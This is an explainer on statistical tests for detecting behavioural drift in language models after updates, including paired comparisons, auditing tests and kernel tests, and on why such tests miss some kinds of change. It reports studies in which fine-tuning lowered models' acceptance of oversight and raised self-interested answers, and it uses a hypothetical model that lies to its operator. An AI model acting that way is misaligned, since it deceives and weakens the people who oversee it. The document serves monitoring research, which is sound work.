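Some questions get aligned answers from almost any model and others from almost none. A paired comparison removes this variation between questions by subtracting the old model's score on each question from the new model's. In an invented example, both models answer each of four questions 20 times.

| Question | Old model aligned | New model aligned | Difference (points) |
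|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 95% | −5 |
| B | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| C | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| D | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Average | 70% | 60% | −10 |

If the tester treats the two columns of scores as unrelated groups, the standard error of the 10-point drop is about 23 points, so the drop looks like noise. The four differences vary much less than the scores, and their average has a standard error of only about 2 points.

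The tester can get an interval by resampling the questions, which means drawing four at random from the original four, allowing repeats, averaging their differences, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages runs from −13.75 to −6.25, which excludes zero. A real test needs far more than four questions. Kaplan drew 10,000 such resamples of whole stems.

Resampling individual replies instead would make the interval too narrow, because a model tends to answer paraphrases of one question similarly. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 360 replies could provide only as much information as about 120 independent ones. Kaplan also points out that a misalignment evaluation by Betley and colleagues uses only eight questions. Collecting more replies to those questions would not raise the number of independent units above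 eight.

A tester who is only concerned about change in one direction can use a directional test. For a drop in the aligned rate, the null hypothesis is that the true rate has stayed the same or risen, and the tester rejects it at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval for the change is below zero. The smallest drop this test detects with 80% power is about 2.5 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a two-sided test, but it cannot detect a rise. The tester must choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing it to match the observed change would double the false alarm rate.

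### How small a shift the test can detect

In Kaplan's null comparisons of 40 model configurations, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight, and never for harmful requests. The false alarm rate was therefore about the expected 5%, or lower.

Kaplan then broke down the noise in the self-interest comparisons by source. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability and the judge for 2% to 16%. The rest came from real differences between models that varied by question. Using more questions would therefore improve precision a lot, and using a better judge very little.

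The table gives the smallest shift, in percentage points, that the instrument would detect 80% of the time in three comparisons where Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning on, two fine-tuned versions | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen with reasoning off, fine-tuned and original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama, fine-tuned and original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

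Precision depends heavily on a model's baseline score. Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, and Llama about 63%. A yes-or-no score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at 95% and 0.48 at 63%, so Llama's answers are more than twice as noisy. Detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request battery is the least precise because it has only 35 questions and no paraphrases.

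A high starting score leaves the model almost no room to improve. Kaplan hoped to detect partial changes by adding a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rated replies from 1 to 7. This helped little for Qwen with reasoning on, because 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct advice already scored 7.

### Drift created on purpose

To check that the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of each model on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and another copy on the same questions with correct answers. Comparing the two copies isolates the effect of the harmful content. Comparing the harmful copy with the original model would also include the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. Training Llama on correct medical advice alone lowered its refusal of harmful requests by 19 points.

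The results for Qwen with reasoning on were as follows.

| Aligned replies | Original | Trained on correct advice | Trained on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Oversight | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Training on harmful advice lowered the self-interest score by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. A second training run with a different random seed gave almost the same figure. The drop was 31 points in Llama, and Qwen's drop was also much larger with reasoning off. The 3-point difference on oversight was too small to be convincing.

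Kaplan repeated the exercise with risky financial advice, which lowered the self-interest score by 41 points in Llama and 6 in Qwen. The drop in Qwen was no longer distinguishable from noise once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

Kaplan had chosen self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on Qwen that used 47 stems to test seven dimensions, including honesty about errors and holding a correct answer under pressure. That run showed that an overall alignment score can hide a large change in one trait. After harmful training, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, but the scores for self-interest and oversight fell by about 18 and 16 points. If all seven dimensions counted equally and the other five stayed the same, those two drops would lower the average by only about 5 points, which is well within the noise of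 that run.

But the largest drops among seven noisy measurements are likely to be partly due to chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for both dimensions and tested them again. The self-interest drop shrank from 18 points to 12 but remained clear, while most of the oversight drop disappeared. A tester who had published the preliminary figures would probably have been too confident about the oversight drop.

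### Showing that little has changed

A test may find no significant change because it had too little data. To support a claim of stability, the tester can instead take as the null hypothesis that the score has shifted by at least some amount that matters, say 5 points. The tester then uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a drop of 5 points or more and a rise of 5 points or more. Passing both is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lie between −5 and +5.

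Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on three-quarters harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version trained on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. Llama trained on correct advice scored 2.2 points lower on self-interest than the original model, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2 and a bound of 8.6 points. Neither shift was statistically significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a 5-point change.

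The Qwen bound leaves out variation between server instances, although the two versions ran on different ones. Kaplan also calculated the bounds after the experiments. Anyone certifying a model as stable should set the acceptable range beforehand, to avoid the temptation to choose one that the results satisfy. The bound also applies only to the configuration tested. When Kaplan switched off reasoning, the same Qwen model showed clear drift.

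### Testing the whole distribution of one score

Comparing average scores can miss a change in how the scores are spread. Suppose every reply from the old model has a toxicity score of 0.1, while nine in ten replies from the new model are harmless and score 0, and the rest score 1. Both models average 0.1, but one in ten of the new model's replies is highly toxic.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare the whole distribution of a behaviour score between 0 and 1. Their test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, both models reply and the scoring function gives the old reply a score b and the new reply a score b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The tester then multiplies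 the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is a tolerance for small changes. The test raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose ε = 0 and the network has learned to output 0.2 for harmless scores and −0.2 for toxic ones. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when the old reply is harmless and the new one toxic, is multiplied by 0.6 in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. Nine prompts of the first sort in a row would raise it from 1 to 20.7. If the models have the same score distribution, gains and losses are equally likely and the expected factor is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and stop at the first alarm. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value would push the false alarm rate above 5%.

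The tolerance ε refers to a distance between the two score distributions,

D = max over φ of (E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)]),

and the null hypothesis is D ≤ ε. This is the same construction as the MMD, with neural networks as the family of functions and scores in place of replies. When the null hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the guarantee still holds. The tolerance acts as a fee on every bet. At ε = 0.076 the wealth loses about 7% per prompt, and only a larger difference between the models can outpace that.

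Richter and colleagues suggest setting ε by measuring a change that the tester considers acceptable. For Llama 3 8B, changing the sampling settings, including raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, moved the toxicity scores by a distance of 0.0038.

In the main experiment, researchers removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning them on harmful replies, and saved each model at ten stages of the process. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama stages closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Stages further from the original took fewer prompts to detect. In null comparisons, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so there was at most one false alarm per model. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment is.

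They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five bundles of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation. All five versions became more toxic on average, and with ε = 0.0038 the test flagged every one. As expected, detection fell when they raised ε towards each version's own distance from the original. For one version, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two settings where ε was above that distance. This could be chance, since a test with a false alarm rate of exactly 5% would produce three or more alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. The estimated distance could also be wrong. In a separate check on models fine-tuned to be toxic, the estimate kept rising as the network trained on more data, which makes it hard to say exactly how much change a given ε permits.

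The test is an omnibus test within a single construct. It responds to any change in the distribution of the toxicity score and to nothing else. It is not directional, because the family contains −φ for every function φ in it, so a drop in toxicity counts as much as a rise. In Richter and colleagues' translation experiment, for example, the test raised an alarm for an improvement. They compared Llama 3, whose average translation score was 0.17, with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that averaged 0.30, and the test raised an alarm within 100 prompts in nearly every run.

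If the wealth never reaches 20, the test has failed to show that the change exceeds ε. The change could still exceed ε, so the tolerance is not an equivalence bound.

### Stances with no aligned answer

Many values, unlike toxicity and self-interest, have no better or worse end. The stance measure that Bhatia and colleagues used treats no answer as correct. They took their questions from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries and removed the purely factual ones. For each reply, they recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to "support", "neutral" and "oppose", rather than a single label. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

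The small Llama model's neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38 when it was trained on real chat conversations, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Training on the synthetic instructions instead raised support by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in its training data. Among relevant examples, 72% of the chat replies were neutral and 67% of the synthetic ones were supportive, although the developers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

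Developers usually follow this kind of fine-tuning with preference optimization, which trains a model to favour replies a rater chose over ones the rater rejected. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes minimal drift with standard datasets, but their results vary. On one such dataset, support for immigration rose by between 0.02 and 0.18 depending on the training algorithm. Support on climate change rose by 0.27 with the SimPO algorithm, a shift not much smaller than the largest ones they attribute to fine-tuning.

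Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected replies in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance. To test it, they generated pairs of opposing replies to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer the supportive one. On immigration, support then rose by 0.53 with the algorithm DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO, and not at all with PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The same preferences can therefore produce a large drift or none, depending on the algorithm, so a provider's description of its training data isn't enough to tell whether a model's values have moved.

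### Did ChatGPT-5 really reverse?

The most dramatic change a targeted test has found in a deployed model is the reversal of ChatGPT-5's harmful and helpful behaviour between August and October 2025. Kirgis and colleagues ran only the October test. The August figures came from the original run of SpiralBench, a public benchmark by their co-author Samuel Paech, so the finding depends on whether the two runs were comparable.

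The two runs were alike in most respects. Kirgis and colleagues kept only the 14 of SpiralBench's 30 opening prompts that they had used. Both runs had 20-turn conversations, and GPT-5 graded both for the same four helpful and four harmful behaviours. Both also included GPT-4o, whose balance of these behaviours was about the same in August and October. If a change in the simulated user or the grading had caused the reversal, GPT-4o's results would probably have shifted too.

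An early SpiralBench leaderboard, reproduced in The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, ranked GPT-5 first with 87 points. This seems to conflict with the August result, since a model with ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour should not have come top. The two results most likely describe different models. OpenAI offered the chat version of GPT-5 under its own API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, and the leaderboard may have ranked the version most businesses used instead.

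There is good evidence that the chat version changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with the 3 October update. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27% to 93% on prompts involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on prompts about emotional dependence. OpenAI built both tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low, and the improvement in ordinary use was probably smaller. OpenAI documented the API name as pointing to "the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so the update should have reached the API as well. However, Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to "early October", so some of the conversations may have taken place before the update.

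The size of the reversal is much less certain than its direction. Each run had only 14 conversations per model, and the 20 turns within a conversation are not independent. The ratio also depends on the grader. GPT-5's grades put the October ratio at roughly ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour, but the two human graders' scores averaged 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful, a ratio of about 2.6 to one. No human graded the August run for this comparison. The human graders also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all eight behaviours. They agreed fairly well on whether ChatGPT had referred the user to outside help (0.68) and hardly at all on whether it had given harmful advice (0.09).

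## Can a test for any change detect every change?

In principle, it can. With a characteristic kernel, the MMD between two different output distributions is above zero, so a large enough sample will reveal the difference. But the required sample size depends on the change. At any realistic sample size, an omnibus test has good power against some kinds of change and almost none against others.

### Consistency and power

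A test is consistent if, for every pair of different distributions P and Q, its power tends to 1 as the number of replies grows. The number of replies needed can depend on P and Q, so consistency doesn't guarantee that any single sample size is enough to detect every change.

No sample size is large enough for a test to reliably detect every change. Suppose a new model behaves exactly like the old one, except that it lies to its operator once in 10,000 replies. A sample of 250 new replies has a 97.5% chance of containing no such lie, in which case it looks just like a sample from the old model. Any test with a 5% false alarm rate, omnibus or targeted, therefore has a power of at most about 7.5%. A test would need at least 19,000 new replies to reach 90% power.

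Consistency is also a poor guide for choosing a test. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the Hamming kernel was far more powerful than the exact-match kernel, even though only the exact-match kernel gives a consistent test.

### A limit on every test

Rare changes are hard to detect, but tests are limited even when all the possible changes are equally large. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves that every test has high power against only a limited number of unrelated kinds of change. Against the rest, its power stays close to its false alarm rate.

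The proof assumes a Gaussian model. Each change has a direction and a size, and the data give a noisy measurement of the change along every direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a change of size 2 moves the measurement along its direction by two standard errors. If a change along one direction does not affect the measurement along another, the two directions are orthogonal and the noise in their measurements is independent.

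Take a test with false alarm rate α and any set of orthogonal directions. Let gᵢ be the largest difference between the test's power and α for changes of size up to K along direction i. Janssen's bound is

Σ gᵢ² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

For α = 0.05 and K = 2, the right-hand side is 0.0475 × 53.6, or about 2.55. A direction in which the test has 55% power contributes (0.55 − 0.05)² = 0.25 to the sum, so there can be at most ten such directions. A one-sided test built for a single direction has 64% power there. If a model could change in a million orthogonal directions, the typical gain in power over the false alarm rate would be at most 0.16 percentage points.

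To prove the bound, let φ be 1 if the test raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. When nothing has changed, φ has mean α and variance α(1 − α). For a change along direction i, let fᵢ be the ratio of the data's new probability to its old probability, minus 1. The gain in power is then the covariance of φ and fᵢ. For orthogonal directions, the variables fᵢ are independent, and each has variance exp(t²) − 1, where t is the size of the change. The sum of the squared covariances, each divided by the variance of its fᵢ, cannot exceed the variance of φ, so φ cannot covary strongly with many of the fᵢ. Rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

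The argument does not depend on how the test reaches its decision, so the bound also covers tests that learn a kernel or train a classifier on part of the data. However, the bound is informative only for changes near the limit of what a test can detect. At K = 3 the right-hand side is already 385, which would allow 55% power in more than 1,500 directions.

### How far the limit applies to text

Janssen's main example compares one sample with a known distribution, but comparing two large samples leads to the same Gaussian model. For a language model, a direction is a pattern of rises and falls in the probabilities of its possible replies. Two patterns are orthogonal if they are uncorrelated across the old model's replies. The number of orthogonal directions is one less than the number of possible replies, so it is practically unlimited.

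The Gaussian model is a good approximation when the sample is large and the change is small, on the order of 1/√n for n replies. (Janssen also constructed a family of distributions for which the bound holds at every sample size.) The approximation fails for large changes. If a new model opens every reply with a phrase the old one never used, a handful of replies is enough to detect the change.

The bound also treats all directions alike, while real updates may favour a few of them. A model that becomes less honest may also start to phrase things differently, which gives an omnibus test another difference to detect. The theorem therefore doesn't show that omnibus tests will miss a loss of honesty, but it does show that consistency alone is not a reason to assume they will detect one.

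### Which changes the classical tests favour

Statisticians had noticed this problem before Janssen's proof. Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, point to simulations in which the most popular consistent tests detected only a few kinds of deviation at moderate sample sizes. These tests include the Cramér–von Mises test, which Zhu and colleagues apply to percentiles in their rank-based test, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Theory suggests that both behave much like a test for a single direction and work best on smooth, broad shifts. According to Janssen, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is roughly a test for a change in the median.

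Inglot and Ledwina studied an alternative test that uses the data to choose how many features to test. They proved that it is as efficient as the best possible test in infinitely many directions. This is consistent with Janssen's bound because, in their theorem, the false alarm rate falls to zero as the sample grows and the changes shrink more slowly than 1/√n. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5% and changes of order 1/√n, the procedure almost always selects a single feature, and its power falls to 5% in directions orthogonal to that feature.

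Economists face a similar limit when they check whether a regression model correctly describes the average of some outcome. Escanciano (2009), in *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests*, proved that omnibus tests have substantial power against small errors only in a finite-dimensional space of alternatives, which the researcher usually doesn't know. An earlier working paper, *On the Asymptotic Power Properties of Specification Tests for Dynamic Parametric Regressions* (2005), reports simulations in which the theory was a good approximation even in small samples. In that paper, Escanciano responded to this limit by designing directional tests, and tests for a few chosen directions, for researchers who have particular errors in mind.

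### One named feature among 100

In an invented example, a tester collects 200 replies from each of two models and measures 100 independent features of every reply, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. One feature is an honesty score, and the other 99 describe things like length and formatting. For each feature, the difference between the models' averages has a standard error of 0.1.

The tester could run a one-sided test for a fall in honesty alone. For an omnibus test, the tester could instead divide each of the 100 differences by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If nothing has changed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 124.3. This test is omnibus only for the averages of these features, but that is enough to illustrate the problem. The table gives the power of both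 tests at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Change | One-sided honesty test | Chi-squared test on 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty falls by 3 standard errors | 91% | 16% |
| Other features shift by 7 standard errors in total, honesty stays the same | 5% | 90% |

When nothing has changed, the chi-squared sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 14. The fall in honesty adds only 3² = 9 to the mean, less than one standard deviation. The shift in the other features adds 7² = 49. If that shift is spread evenly over the 99 features, each one moves by 0.7 standard errors, which is too little to notice alone, but together these movements nearly always trigger an alarm.

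A fall of 3 standard errors here is 0.3 standard deviations. To detect it with 90% power, the honesty test needs about 190 replies per model and the chi-squared test about 1,100, nearly six times as many. With 400 features instead of 100, the chi-squared test would need more than ten times as many replies as the honesty test.

A better omnibus test would not remove this loss of power. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, use the known result that, for this kind of problem, the chi-squared test has the highest guaranteed power against a shift of given length in an unknown direction. Other tests can do better against some shifts only by doing worse against others. For example, a test that raises an alarm whenever any of the 100 differences exceeds 3.47 standard errors would have 35% power against the fall in honesty, about twice that of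 the chi-squared test. Against the evenly spread shift, it would have 24% power, compared with 90% for the chi-squared test.

### Kernel tests in many dimensions

Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it matters how kernel tests behave as the number of dimensions d grows. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that the MMD itself can shrink as dimensions are added. The error in estimating the MMD from a sample does not depend on d, which had been one reason for optimism. They argue that this is misleading, because if the MMD shrinks while the error stays the same, the MMD becomes harder to distinguish from zero.

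They also argue that some earlier simulations made the problem easier as d grew. In one of Gretton and colleagues' experiments, the two distributions differed by the same amount in every dimension, so each added dimension brought more evidence. Reddi and colleagues instead held constant the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. In one experiment, they compared two Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and means that differed only in the first dimension, by 1. The power of the MMD test fell as d grew, whatever the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel (the distance over which similarity fades).

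In this example the squared MMD is approximately

1 / (γ²(1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)),

where γ is the bandwidth. A common rule sets γ to the median distance between data points, which here is about √d. The squared MMD then falls from about 0.03 with 10 dimensions to 0.0004 with 1,000. If γ stays at 1, it is below 10⁻²⁴ with only 100 dimensions. The median rule was the best choice for Gaussian data, but in a similar experiment with Laplace distributions, larger bandwidths worked better.

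A shrinking MMD doesn't prove that power is lost, because the noise in the estimate may shrink too. Ramdas and colleagues calculated the power directly for distributions that differ only in their means. When the features are independent with equal variance, the bandwidth is large and the shift is small, the power of the Gaussian-kernel test at the 5% level is approximately

Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − 1.645),

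where n is the number of replies per model and Ψ is the length of the shift in standard deviations. To keep the same power, n must grow in proportion to √d, so 100 times as many dimensions require ten times as many replies.

Ramdas and colleagues describe their main result as a "free lunch". In high dimensions, the Gaussian-kernel test is as powerful against a shift in means as specialised tests that compare only means, and it can also detect other differences, such as a change in variance. But those specialised tests also spread their power over all d dimensions, because they are designed to detect a shift in any direction. The Gaussian-kernel test's generality therefore involves no loss of power only when the tester has no particular direction in mind. With the numbers from the honesty example (n = 200, Ψ = 0.3 and d = 100), the formula gives a power of 16%, the same as for the chi-squared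 test.

### Low-dimensional structure and learned kernels

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, object that these results ignore structure in the data. A photograph has as many coordinates as pixels, but photographs of one object from different angles may vary only in the angle. Such data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They proved that a kernel test's power then depends on the intrinsic dimension, the manifold's own number of dimensions. In their experiments, raising image resolution didn't reduce the power. A classical alternative in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) has the same advantage.

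Even when the sample size depends on the intrinsic dimension, the test can need many samples. In Cheng and Xie's theory, the number of samples that guarantees good power grows as Δ^(−2 − d/(2β)), where Δ is the squared difference between the two densities added up over the surface, d is now the intrinsic dimension, and β measures how smooth the densities are. At β = 2, the smoothest case they cover, halving Δ multiplies the required sample by about 6 if d = 2 and by 128 if d = 20. The guarantee also requires a suitable bandwidth, and on images of handwritten digits, a bandwidth much smaller than the median distance worked better.

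Cheng and Xie mention features extracted by neural networks as a natural case of manifold data, which is encouraging for embeddings. However, they ran their experiments on images, and the number of intrinsic dimensions in the embeddings of a chatbot's replies would have to be measured.

Another response is to learn the kernel from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, note that a Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way everywhere. In one of their examples, two distributions have nine clusters each, centred at the same points, and differ only in the shapes of the clusters. A Gaussian kernel needs many samples to detect the difference, whereas a neural network can learn a different measure of similarity for each cluster.

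They train the network on part of the data to maximise the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, a ratio that largely determines the test's power in large samples. They then run the test on the remaining data. The table compares the power of their learned kernel with that of a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they tuned the same way, and with that of a test based on a classifier's accuracy.

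| Comparison | Tuned Gaussian kernel | Classifier accuracy | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits, 400 of each | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Two collections of photographs meant to be equivalent, about 1,000 from each | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Particle physics data with and without Higgs bosons, 3,000 of each | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The learned kernel helped greatly with images, for which Liu and colleagues used a type of network designed for them. It made little difference on the physics data, which have only four dimensions. With 1,000 samples of those data, it did slightly worse than the tuned Gaussian kernel (0.11 against 0.13).

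A learned kernel can recover power when the network can learn to represent the change from the available replies. Janssen's bound still applies, so a test with a learned kernel must also have low power against small changes in most directions.

### What the choice of kernel decides

For small changes and large samples, an MMD test behaves like a weighted version of the chi-squared test. The kernel determines a set of orthogonal directions and a weight for each. The test statistic is essentially the weighted sum of squared differences along these directions. If a bounded kernel has infinitely many directions, their weights must shrink towards zero because their sum is finite.

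Suppose a kernel gives reply length a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0.01. A change in length of 3.2 standard errors raises an alarm 90% of the time, while an equal change in honesty raises one about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. The test is consistent against both changes, meaning it would almost certainly detect either one given enough replies, but detecting the change in honesty 90% of the time takes nearly 40 times as many.

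A classifier involves a similar choice. Liu and colleagues proved that testing a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test whose kernel's only feature is whether the classifier labels a reply as old or new. The classifier learns that feature from the training replies, and its design limits what it can learn. For example, a classifier that receives only word counts cannot learn to detect a change in word order.

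Anyone who picks a kernel, an embedding or a classifier is therefore also choosing which changes to look for, usually without saying so. The Hamming kernel compares which tokens appear at each position. An embedding captures the differences it learned to represent in training, which may not include the difference between admitting a mistake and hiding it.

Janssen advises statisticians to learn which alternatives each test in their software detects best, and to choose a test with the likely alternatives in mind. Someone monitoring a language model can learn this by experiment. For example, Kaplan's copies trained on harmful advice have a known shift in self-interest, so a tester could measure how many replies a given omnibus test needs to distinguish these copies from those trained on correct advice.

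## Why do harmless changes of style set off alarms?

When OpenAI cut back on bullet points in GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, the probabilities of many replies must have changed. An omnibus test that raised an alarm over this update would have correctly rejected P = Q, so it would not have been a false alarm in the statistical sense. A tester who wanted to know whether the model's values had changed might still find the alarm useless, because an omnibus test detects any change in the distribution of replies.

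The usual checks on false alarms therefore don't help. A null comparison contains no change of style, so a test can pass it and still raise an alarm after nearly every update. Suppose a provider makes 100 updates that all change the model's style, five of which also change a value. A test with 90% power against each update will raise about 90 alarms, of which four or five involve a value, even though its false alarm rate is 5%. Collecting more replies makes this worse, because the test then detects smaller changes of style.

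### An example with two features

Suppose a tester scores every reply on two features: style, such as the amount of formatting, and a value, such as willingness to accept oversight. Each score has a standard deviation of 1. A linear kernel multiplies two replies' style scores, multiplies their value scores, and adds the two products. The squared MMD is then the sum of the squared differences in the average scores. If an update moves average style by 0.6 and the average value score by 0.1,

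MMD² = 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37.

The shift in style is six times as large as the shift in the value, so its square is 36 times as large and accounts for 97% of the squared MMD. If the value had not shifted at all, the MMD would have been 0.600 instead of 0.608.

A stricter threshold would not help either. With 200 replies from each model, the standard error of each difference is 0.1, so the style shift is six standard errors and the value shift is one. If the p-value threshold were lowered from 0.05 to 0.001, the style shift would still trigger an alarm, and an update that changed only the value would be harder to detect. When each feature is tested separately, detecting the style shift with 90% power takes about 60 replies per model, and detecting the value shift takes about 2,100.

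Multiplying every value score by six would make the two contributions equal, but the tester must first decide which feature measures the value, and that requires naming a construct.

### Style in embeddings

The evidence suggests that a kernel on embeddings is sensitive to style, even though developers train general-purpose embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 ways of representing text on tasks that depend on style, such as grouping texts by author. General-purpose embeddings did worse than embeddings built to capture style, but they still contained a good deal of stylistic information. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to predict which of five equal groups a text belonged to on various linguistic features, leaving out features that might reveal the topic. Classifiers using general-purpose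 models such as E5 and Qwen3-Embedding were 43% to 49% accurate, compared with 58% for the best style embedding and 20% for guessing.

Style also affects the distances between embeddings. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, used 73 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey, each in a different style, and 73 of Félix Fénéon's short news items, which cover many topics in one style. When GPT-4o rewrote the news items in Queneau's 73 styles, their embeddings spread further apart in all twelve models tested, in both French and English. The results for the bus journey were mixed. In English, half of the models placed Queneau's varied retellings significantly closer together than versions rewritten in a single style. In most models, topic had a larger effect than style.

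The stronger effect of topic does little to protect an omnibus test from changes of style. Both models answer the same prompts, so topic varies little between the two samples, and style probably makes up more of the remaining variation. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) embedded 30 replies for each of 20 prompts and found the directions along which replies to the same prompt varied most. A language model that labelled these directions mostly linked them to reply length and shared vocabulary. The result comes from one embedding model and one automatic labeller, but it suggests that a kernel on embeddings can give heavy weight to verbosity.

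### Training embeddings to ignore style

In principle, a developer could train an embedding model to ignore style. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tried this with a small model. Each training example had three texts: an original passage, a longer rewrite that kept its facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as magnesium replaced by beryllium. Before training, the model gave so much more weight to shared wording than to facts that it placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases.

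After training that rewarded the model for ranking the faithful rewrite first, it did so in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but it still ranked the altered copy first most of the time. On a separate collection of texts rewritten in several styles, the average similarity between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96.

This made the model worse at other tasks. When it had to find other versions of a text in a large collection, its precision fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. A classifier using its embeddings to tell whether one sentence supported or contradicted another dropped from 87% accuracy to 70%. That drop matters for values because a reply that admits a mistake contradicts one that denies it, yet the two may share most of their words. The embeddings also became nearly useless for judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, as their correlation with expert ratings fell from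 0.21 to 0.02.

Some of the gain may come from length. The faithful rewrites averaged 574 words and the altered copies 116, so the model could have learned to favour text that looked like an expanded rewrite. Adeola found almost no relation between a rewrite's length and the model's preference for it, which counts against a simple bias towards longer text. But every rewrite also differed in style from every altered copy, and the experiment cannot rule out that the model used this difference. The training targeted facts, and it has not been tested on preserving differences in values.

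### Detecting a changed model by its word count

A test can detect that a model has changed without representing the meaning of its texts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduced each text to a single number, such as its word count or a sentiment score, and compared the distributions of that number with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. As a null comparison, they split each model's texts in half and compared how predictable the two halves were to GPT-2. The smallest of the five p-values was 0.23.

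To measure sensitivity, they mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They compared pairs of mixtures in which the successor's share differed slightly. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each feature distinguished, with 22,000 texts in each mixture.

| Feature | 10-point difference in share | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
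| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Sentence embedding reduced to one number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count was the most sensitive single feature. The embedding did much worse, but reducing it to one number discarded most of its information. This is therefore weak evidence about tests on full embeddings. The experiment compared two models whose values may also have differed, but it still shows that a change in length alone can trigger an alarm.

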